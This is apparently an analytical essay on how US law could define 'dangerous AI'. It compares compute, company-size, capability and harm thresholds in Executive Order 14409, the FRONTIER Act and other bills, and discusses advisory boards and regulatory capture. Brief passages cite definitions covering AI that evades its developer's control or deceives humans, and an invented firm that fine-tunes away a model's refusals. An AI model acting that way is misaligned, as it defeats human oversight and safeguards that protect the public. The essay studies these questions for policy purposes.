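# Who should define "dangerous AI" in law: advisory boards, expert panels and the risk of regulatory capture

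## Who decides what counts as dangerous AI

A law on dangerous AI needs a legal test, the wording or number that determines which models or developers have duties under it. American proposals mostly target frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level) and catastrophic risk (mass casualties or very large damage). Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about which models and developers the test should cover, and at least as much about who should decide. U.S. drug, nuclear and financial regulators have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, usually with a panel of outside experts involved.

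President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark (a standardised test with secret contents) of AI models' cyber capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and to set a threshold on it. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, consults other officials and then determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If a model is above the threshold, the government would like access to it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers can release models below the threshold without contacting anyone.

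The developer can't look up whether its model qualifies. The order doesn't define the term, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) pointed out in July in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework, but according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, it didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The developer can do little except ask the government whether its model qualifies.

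The order's scheme for frontier models is voluntary, and the order rules out reading its frontier-model section as authority for mandatory licensing. But the Commerce Department could also turn to export-control law. On 12 June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government ordered it to suspend access for all non-US nationals. Anthropic called the order an "export controls directive"; the government had not published it, Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this use of the law as unprecedented. DW reported that Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a government evaluation of "diversion risks" in a post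 quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. As far as the public record shows, nobody defined a dangerous model when the restrictions were imposed or when they were lifted.

### Writing, applying and revising the test

Deciding what counts as dangerous AI involves writing a legal test, applying it to particular models, and revising it later, because a threshold that covers a handful of models one year may cover dozens the next. Arguments about "who should regulate AI" tend to treat these three jobs as if one body had to do them all.

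Under Executive Order 14409, one official, the NSA Director, comes close to deciding what counts as dangerous AI. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) objects that the Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. The main appeal of these centers is that they don't rely on money from AI developers. However, they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be more independent of the companies than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

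Six kinds of body can take a share of the work:

| Body | Writing the test | Applying it to a model | Revising it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congress | Puts a definition in a statute | Hardly ever; it would need a law for each model | Amends the statute |
| Federal agency | Fills in whatever the statute leaves open | Decides whether a model meets the test | Issues a new rule, if the statute allows it |
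| Expert board | Recommends wording | Reviews the evidence on a model | Recommends changes |
| Private evaluators | Build the measurements behind the test | Run them and report the results | Replace measurements that no longer discriminate |
| Developer | Proposes drafts and comments on others | Tests its own model and declares the result | Supplies evidence that the test is out of date |
| Court | Interprets the wording or strikes it down | Settles disputes over a model | Only through the cases that reach it |

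Current proposals divide the work differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, an official in the Commerce Department would license private organizations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarizes a draft under which only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The framework behind Anthropic's draft leaves out any developer whose models are not very large. It also leaves out those with neither annual AI revenue above $500 million nor an AI research budget above $1 billion. A small company whose model excels at hacking could therefore be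 covered by the executive order but not by Anthropic's framework.

### What exists in the United States now

Congress has not written a legal test for frontier models. In early December 2026, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas belonged in a final bill, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The accord that six technology chief executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary. In August, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent.

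That could change after the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) counts at least 56 Democratic seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The president can also still veto bills. For these reasons, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) treats gridlock as a real possibility and expects laws in states such as California and New York to keep setting the baseline for companies.

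The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the federal body that tests AI models, has no statutory standard to test them against. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration launched it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. As of June 2026, Congress had not formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The House draft described there would have done so and provided $100 million a year. The center gets $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which is mainly about doubts over the center's independence.

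### What an advisory committee is

When a federal agency lacks expertise, it often sets up an advisory committee, which includes outside experts and advises the agency without deciding for it. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, count 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023, including 264 in the Department of Health and Human Services. Congress passed the act in 1972 because committees had multiplied and often worked out of sight. A Senate report that year warned of "subjective influence not in the public interest". The Environmental Law Reporter's *The Federal Advisory Committee System* adds that industrial interests had historically dominated the committees on environmental matters.

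The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) mostly sets procedural rules. Before a committee can meet, the agency must file a charter that sets out the committee's objectives, duties, expected costs, number of meetings and end date, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch*. The charter normally lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. A federal officer calls and attends the meetings and approves the agenda. Meetings are open to the public by default, with advance notice, and outsiders can inspect the records.

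The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024) requires a committee's members to have a fair balance of points of view for the work it does, which leaves much room for disagreement about who represents which view. The law that establishes the committee must also contain safeguards against improper influence by the authority that appoints its members and by any special interest. Political control is pressure from the officials who appoint, fund or dismiss experts, while capture is pressure from the companies. Barring company employees from a board does not stop an official from dismissing members for unwelcome advice.

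FACA also states that committees only advise, and that the responsible official or agency decides. There are exceptions. Under the charter rules in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, a charter can include duties beyond advice if it specifies the legal authority for them. Congress can also exempt a committee from any part of FACA in the law that creates it. An expert AI board could therefore have real power, but only if Congress authorized it. When a committee that advises the president issues a public report, the Act requires the president to tell Congress within a year what action will follow, or why none will. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and this requirement should apply if the council publishes it.

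Much expert advice falls outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). FACA exempts committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve, panels that the National Academy of Sciences creates, and groups that consist wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. It also doesn't cover subcommittees that report to a parent committee. As Executive Order 14409 describes the process, officials alone set the threshold for a covered frontier model. If that is what happens in practice, FACA gives the public no right to a charter, a balanced membership or an open meeting.

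### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit rather than the public's. The state can give companies subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products and legally enforced prices, none of which they can get alone. In return, the industry gives political parties the votes and money they need. A large company may welcome an expensive licence because a start-up can't afford one, so strict rules are not evidence against capture.

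Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a higher bar for claiming capture than a loose reading of Stigler, which would find it wherever a company likes a rule. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture therefore needs a defensible account of what the public interest was, evidence that policy shifted away from it, and evidence of deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public gets less from regulation than it should but more than it would from no regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping the rules or starting over.

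Whether a company's policy request suggests regulatory capture depends on the standard used. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A reader of Stigler would reasonably ask what OpenAI gains from this. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the request doesn't prove capture, because a better-funded tester may be what the public needs. Capture can also involve companies other than those being regulated. For example, a firm that sells audits gains from a law that requires them.

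The familiar route to regulatory capture is money, including donations, consulting fees, shares and the prospect of a well-paid job after government. Conflict-of-interest rules deal with part of this, but they do much less about officials' dependence on companies for information. AI developers hold the models, the training records and many of the people who understand them, so an official who sees only what a company chooses to show may reach the company's conclusion without being paid. Some of the government's tests also come from industry. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI models, worked with CAISSI on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem and has tested roughly 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This isn't capture, and the government may well be better off with the benchmark, but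 it does show that industry has much of the expertise. The remedy would be to give the government access to models and staff who can run their own tests, which rules about shareholdings don't provide.

Then there is shared outlook. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls it cultural capture: regulators who identify with the people they regulate, admire them or move in the same circles come to see things their way, quite sincerely. It fits Carpenter and Moss's definition awkwardly, because nobody has to intend it. In AI the pool of people with first-hand knowledge of frontier models is small, and a board that drew only on former employees of a few laboratories would bring those laboratories' assumptions along. (A board drawn only from AI safety organizations would have the same trouble with different assumptions.)

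### Technical findings and acceptable risk

Part of defining dangerous AI would be outside the expertise of even an honest, independent and well-informed panel of experts.

DualChem, for example, has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale found that models generally get about half of them right and the best about 67%, and that models mostly go on to answer even when they recognise a question as potentially dual-use. Those are technical findings, which another laboratory could show to be wrong by repeating the tests. More test items wouldn't settle whether a model that scores 67% is too dangerous to release, or how many deaths make a risk "catastrophic" in a bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Two people can accept that estimate and still disagree about whether to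 continue developing AI, because one of them cares more about the diseases it might cure, or about what happens if China develops it first.

The case for experts rests on their speed and knowledge. In mid-September 2026, with several AI bills pending and the industry's own leaders calling for a slower pace, the House had one week of business left before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on the test without having the general ability, so evaluators need fresh questions that no model has seen. Congress is not going to amend a statute every time a test needs replacing. But fast decisions can be hard to scrutinize. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models very fast, reversed itself in three weeks,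 and gave outsiders little means to judge either decision.

The case for elected lawmakers is that acceptable risk is a value judgment, and a chemist's or a computer scientist's values carry no special weight. The people who would bear the risk can vote out a legislator but not a panel. They also have views on AI. In a September poll by AP and the research organization NORC, 64% of Americans said it was developing "too fast". But Congress is also vulnerable to capture, and Stigler's theory was about politicians as much as regulators.

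An obvious compromise is for lawmakers to name the harm and the level of risk they won't accept, and for experts to work out which models reach it. This seems broadly right, but the two roles are hard to separate. Executive Order 14409 sets its threshold on cyber capabilities alone, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent but couldn't hack anything. The president made that choice before any NSA analyst ran a test. The technical work also involves value judgments. Whoever picks the score that triggers a duty has to decide how many harmless models to catch for each dangerous one missed, and a legislator who reads only the final number may never notice that someone made this decision.

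## Writing the legal test: computing power, capability or harm

Drafters can base a legal test for dangerous AI on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company behind it, what the model can do, or how much harm it might cause. A developer can find the computing power and company size in its own records. Capability and harm are much closer to what people fear, but in practice an expert will have to test the model or estimate its risks before the law can apply to it.

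In 2026, members of Congress proposed legal tests based on computing power, capability and harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from computing power, adds company size, and ties developers' duties to a definition of catastrophic risk. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote a capability test into the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban systems that outperform humans. None has become law, and all lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Some of the wording needs fixing, and anyone who revives the bills will have a chance to do so.

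### Training compute

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and a compute threshold counts these operations. Engineers use a rule of thumb for language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, each a bit shorter than a word. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust it. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

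That would put it just above the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". (The copy dated 22 July, the day before the bill's introduction, prints the number as "10✖26", which literally means 260.) A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

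President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a computing threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, also uses it, according to Congress Docket's summary. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high. The Sanders-Casar bill for a temporary pause on advanced AI does the same, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

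Training compute is only a proxy for danger, but it is attractive as a legal test because a developer knows the rough figure before training starts, and an outsider can check it against chips, electricity and bills. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), the expert group that Newsom convened, compared possible thresholds. It found training compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, though best combined with other measures. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, so a threshold can pick out the few that deserve a closer look and leave the rest alone. They don't think compute should decide what a developer must then do about the risk. On this view, a compute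 threshold needs experts only to choose the number, so it depends less on expert judgment than any of the other tests.

The computing threshold may miss some biological models. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences may not be a foundation model under the FRONTIER Act, because nobody designed it for general output. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The House bill has no separate threshold for these models.

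A developer can also use a large model to write training material for a small one, a technique called distillation, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification. That list doesn't obviously include the compute the large model used to write the material. Many models also do better if they spend longer on each problem after release, which a threshold on training compute doesn't measure. Sara Hooker (2024) concluded from shifts like these, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work.

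Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024. He objected that it looked only at the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might turn out to be as dangerous or worse. A year later he signed SB 53, with its threshold of 10^26. (SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report things, so a wrongly drawn line costs less.)

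### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today to reach a given level of skill at breaking into computer systems. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so the compute required falls over time. If it falls by a factor of *g* every year, the same skill takes 10^26 / *g*^*t* operations after *t* years.

| Yearly fall in compute required | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
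| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

At any of these rates, a developer can almost immediately build a model with the skill without crossing 10^26. The 10^25 threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill lasts only a little longer. It would still barely cover the model after two years if the computing requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, but would stop covering it within 16 months if the requirement falls by a factor of 6 each year.

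*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) used results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the interval to between about 1.8 and 5.3. The row for 3 times a year is therefore close to the central estimate, and the row for 6 is a little beyond the fast end.

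I would not rely heavily on the central estimate. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the computing power needed for skill at hacking or virology falls at the same rate. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) re-examined the record in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, partly by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring what was lost. Most of the gains they could explain depended on scale, with newer methods helping large training runs far more than small ones. If so, efficiency has improved much more slowly for a hobbyist than for a well-funded company, and the models most likely to escape the computing threshold are those from companies training not far below it.

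V3, a model the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a real example. According to the company's technical report, it uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and a third of the Sanders-Casar one. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was competitive with the leading American models of the time. That doesn't make it dangerous, but a legal test based on either compute threshold would have excluded it whether or not it was.

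Meanwhile the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed line also catches more and more models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Many of those will be ordinary by then. A fixed threshold therefore gets worse in both directions at once, and moving it only helps with one of them. If an official raises it to let the ordinary models go, more dangerous small ones escape; if an official lowers it to catch the small ones, the law covers half the industry. (The FRONTIER Act allows only increases.)

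Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. It would cover a fairly steady number of new models, around 14 to 16 a year. This makes sense if the worry is about unknown abilities that appear first in the biggest models, but much less sense for a known danger, such as help with a nerve agent. A model that can give such help doesn't become safer when someone else trains a bigger one.

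### Company size

Size tests exist mostly to spare small companies the paperwork. SB 53 keeps its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which have trained a frontier model and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act has two tiers above the basic one, both measured over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI-related development spending |
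| --- | --- | --- |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay a third party to audit their compliance with it every year. Independent verification organizations (IVOs), the bill's name for its licensed private assessors, would assess only very large developers.

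A company must meet both conditions to count. A laboratory that spends $9 billion of investors' money on research and sells almost nothing would not be a large frontier developer, however capable its model. Such a company is plausible in AI, where research can come years before a product. Anthropic's framework closes this gap by requiring either high revenue or high spending. The House bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer near the threshold moves closer to it by testing its models more thoroughly. I doubt many companies would cut their safety teams to stay under $1 billion, but there's no reason to let them avoid the rules that way.

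Some researchers would go further and regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying the law to developers based on characteristics of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Much of what worries people is how a company behaves, such as whether it protects its models from theft, how it uses unreleased models internally, and whether staff can raise an alarm. A test applied to each model leads to arguments over where one model ends and the next begins. It also does little to constrain a company that builds something risky and never releases it. And a company's annual spending changes more slowly, and with less room for dispute, than the definition of a computing operation.

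The proposal is strongest when only a few rich companies can build dangerous models. The efficiency estimates suggest that this will stop being true for any particular capability, perhaps within two or three years of its first appearance. Rules for companies would still cover whoever reaches a new capability first, which matters a lot because that is when people know least about it. But they would not cover a 30-person company that catches up later. The California working group was also wary of borrowing standard measures of company size, such as headcount, from other industries. A small AI company can have a very large effect, while a large company may use AI only to answer customers' emails.

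Accountants can check a company's size, so a size test leaves almost nothing for an expert panel to decide. Lawyers could still dispute which companies to count. A developer could put its research in one company and its sales in another, which is why these laws add up the figures for "affiliates". The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers only companies that control each other "through an intermediary" or share a controller in that way. A parent that owns its laboratory directly might therefore argue that the two are not affiliates.

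### Capability

Senator Warner's bill, S. 5061, introduced on 21 July 2026, defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that "pose a serious risk" to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The definition has no numerical threshold, and it also covers systems that combine several models. A provider of such a model would have to give the NSA access to it, including its weights (the values of its parameters), at least 21 days before release, and enter it in a public registry.

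A capability test covers small efficient models, distilled models and biology models if they are good at something dangerous, but that is hard to establish. An evaluator can give a model a set of hacking exercises, or compare how well novices plan a laboratory task with and without its help. High scores are fairly convincing evidence of dangerous capability, but low scores are not convincing evidence of its absence, because the model may have refused to help, the tester may have asked badly, or someone may later find a way to get much more out of it. Brief testing with a list of questions will therefore clear models that a patient criminal could use.

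The duty to hand over a model applies only if the model is dangerous, but nobody knows whether it is until someone has tested it. Under Warner's bill, the provider has to decide. A compute threshold avoids this problem because the developer can count operations without knowing what the model can do.

The wording is also broad. High performance at writing software could pose a serious risk to national security, and so, arguably, could high performance at writing persuasive letters. Much of the definition comes from Biden's Executive Order 14110, which covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform well at such tasks. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. Warner's version drops the examples and the word "easily". Without that word, it is hard to see what the definition excludes,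 because almost any capable model could be made dangerous with enough further training.

Warner's bill leaves the rest of the definition to experts. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which includes officials and outside specialists, would develop a technical evaluation process to determine which capabilities, or combinations of them, count as high performance at dangerous tasks. Of the tests in these bills, this one gives an expert body the clearest role in the definition, but that part of the bill doesn't make the Board's findings binding on providers or courts. The Board must meet within 120 days of enactment but has no deadline for producing its process, and the duty to give the NSA access is not delayed in the meantime. A provider could contest the need to register, but if it wrongly decides that its model isn't covered, it faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day after a seven-day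 correction period. A cautious company would therefore submit all its models, leaving the NSA with many chatbots to review.

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban artificial superintelligence outright, and it defines superintelligence by capability. The sponsors have changed that definition at least once. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September the definition was an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A system could also qualify if it could destroy or disempower humanity.

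Under the earlier wording, a model that equals an average office worker at law, medicine, coding and translation arguably meets "match or exceed" across "a broad range" of tasks. Under the later version, it would have to outperform humans in most domains. It is unclear which humans this means, and AI systems will surpass the average adult years before they surpass the best specialist in each field. There is also no agreed list of domains from which to count a majority. A court could settle these questions eventually, but a company has to know the answers before it trains the model.

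The part of the definition about disempowering humanity has a clearer meaning but is even harder to test, because nobody can run the experiment. An evaluator would have to look for warning signs, and the bill names some. It also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Evaluators already know how to measure help with weapons, at least roughly. Deception is a poor candidate for a ban unless the law says how much and in what setting, since any decent chatbot can deceive in harmless ways, such as bluffing in a card game.

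Vague wording is a bigger problem in this bill than in Warner's because some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The U.S. Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The ruling is a limited threat to these bills, because the Court objected mainly to making judges imagine a typical version of the crime and guess at its risk. It did not object in general to laws based on how risky somebody's actual conduct was. A definition of superintelligence tied to published tests would stand a better chance in court than one that leaves a jury to decide what "most domains"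 means.

### Expected harm

The third bill starts from the damage. In the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to happen in one of these ways:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
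- It acts without meaningful human oversight and commits a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The House bill's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, which has almost the same sentence. SB 53 covers "expert-level" help with a weapon, while the House bill covers help that isn't publicly available, and California doesn't list cyber weapons in that sentence. The different tests for help could matter because a model that walks a beginner through published chemistry might be giving expert-level help, but a developer could say that all the information was publicly available. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used mass casualties or $500 million in damage. None of these numbers comes from a finding that something changes at that level. Legislators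 had to pick a figure, and SB 53's thresholds have the advantage that companies already work with them.

Training compute determines which models the House bill covers, and the figures set out which dangers a covered developer has to look for and manage. A small model could pose a catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense and still fall outside the bill, because its developer never used enough computing power.

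The definition also deliberately leaves out many harms. A thousand frauds of $2 million each would not qualify, because although they do more than $1 billion of damage in total, they are not a single incident. Loss of share value doesn't count as property damage, so a model that caused a trillion-dollar fall in the stock market would not qualify on that ground. A model that led people to suicide one at a time would not qualify either. Lawmakers may have good reasons to address these harms in other laws, and a statute that covered everything AI could do wrong would be unusable.

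This is a test of severity more than of expected harm, which is probability multiplied by size. A 60% chance of an accident that kills 20 people has an expected toll of 12 deaths and falls outside the definition, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 10,000 has an expected toll of 10 and falls inside it if the risk is "material". The bill doesn't give a probability at which a risk becomes material. Engineers can estimate the probability of an aviation or nuclear power accident from parts that have failed before. There is no such record for a model that evades its developer's control and kills a great many people, and competent experts' estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

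Probability also appears in another definition, which may be the most important one in the bill. The IVOs would assess whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. For example, a developer might expect its model to save 50,000 lives by speeding up medical research. If an assessor sees a 1% chance that the model helps someone start a pandemic that kills a million people, that is 10,000 expected deaths, and the model passes. It would fail at 6%, which is 60,000 expected deaths. Nobody can measure the difference between 1% and 6% here, and the estimate of 50,000 lives may come from the developer, which wants to sell the model.

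The House bill would let a licensed private body decide what risk is acceptable, a question one might expect a legislature to keep. Congress would require that benefits outweigh risks, and the private body would decide whether they do. Many citizens would refuse a 1% chance of a million deaths whatever the benefits, and this test does not account for their view.

### Three developers

The differences are easier to see with cases. The following companies are invented.

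**Atlas** is a large laboratory. It trained a general model with 5 × 10^26 operations, and over three years it earned $20 billion and spent $30 billion on AI development. **Birch** has 40 employees. It trained an efficient model with 2 × 10^25 operations that is excellent at finding and exploiting software flaws, and over the same three years it earned $30 million and spent $200 million. **Cobalt** downloaded an open model, which its original developer had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tuned it with another 10^22 so that it stopped refusing questions about dangerous viruses. Cobalt has earned and spent a few million dollars.

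| Test | Atlas | Birch | Cobalt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute above 10^26 (FRONTIER Act) | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Company size (FRONTIER Act) | Very large developer | Below both tiers | Below both tiers |
| Dangerous capability (Warner bill) | Covered if its model is good at dangerous tasks | Covered | Covered if the model's answers are good enough |
| Compute of at least 10^25 (Sanders-Casar pause) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
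| Catastrophic harm (FRONTIER Act) | Must manage the risk | May pose the risk, without the duties | May pose the risk, probably without the duties |

Cobalt is hard to classify under the FRONTIER Act. The Act counts the original training run, which puts Cobalt's finished model above 10^26 operations. But it defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model with that much compute, and Cobalt contributed a twenty-thousandth of the total. SB 53 more clearly excludes Cobalt, because the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. As The Standard described it, the Sanders-Casar pause would bar anyone from fine-tuning a covered system, including Cobalt and every hospital that adapts a large open model to summarize patients' notes.

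Birch and Cobalt are arguably the companies a government most needs to know about. The FRONTIER Act's compute and size tests miss Birch and probably Cobalt. The lower threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill covers both, along with many harmless models. Under Warner's bill, the government finds them only if someone runs the right evaluation or they volunteer. Neither is very likely for a company with 40 employees that has never heard of the Board.

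A sensible law would probably combine cheap tests with expensive ones. Compute or spending can determine which companies have to submit models for testing, and the results can determine what those companies have to do. A compute line of 10^26 would miss Birch's model. The EU's AI Act would cover it with a lower line of 10^25, and the European Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A similar clause in an American law with a line at 10^26 would let someone designate Birch's model without covering every other model of its size. It would also give that person considerable power over a small company, based on evidence that may be secret and that Birch may not be able to afford to contest.

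## Choosing who may change the test

A legal test for dangerous AI can go out of date within a few years, so a law also has to settle who may change it. Until someone does, a company with a very capable model below the old threshold remains exempt, while a company with an ordinary model above it keeps paying for audits and reports. Both have reason to lobby over any revision, and their chances of success depend on who decides and on what happens if the decision-maker does nothing.

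### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds and publish a decision, with reasons, on whether an increase is warranted. A new threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after its final publication.

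The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the thresholds that best cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. When efficient models grow more capable, a dangerous model needs less computing power, so following this instruction would mean lowering the thresholds. But the bill lets the Under Secretary only raise them.

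Birch, the invented company with the efficient hacking model, is below the compute threshold. If criminals used its model to break into hospitals, prosecutors could charge them, but the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold to cover the model. The commerce secretary couldn't issue an emergency order against it either, because the bill allows those only for frontier models. The bill would also limit states' ability to respond by barring them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. This ban applies to developers both above and below the federal threshold.

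The reviews would also favor those who want an increase. A large company can argue for one at every review, while a group that worries about small models can only ask for no change. Late reviews would mainly hurt companies whose models have become ordinary, so those companies would be the ones pressing to hold reviews on time. An increase might also be hard to undo. The Under Secretary could argue that repealing a regulation merely restores the number Congress wrote, but the bill doesn't expressly allow it.

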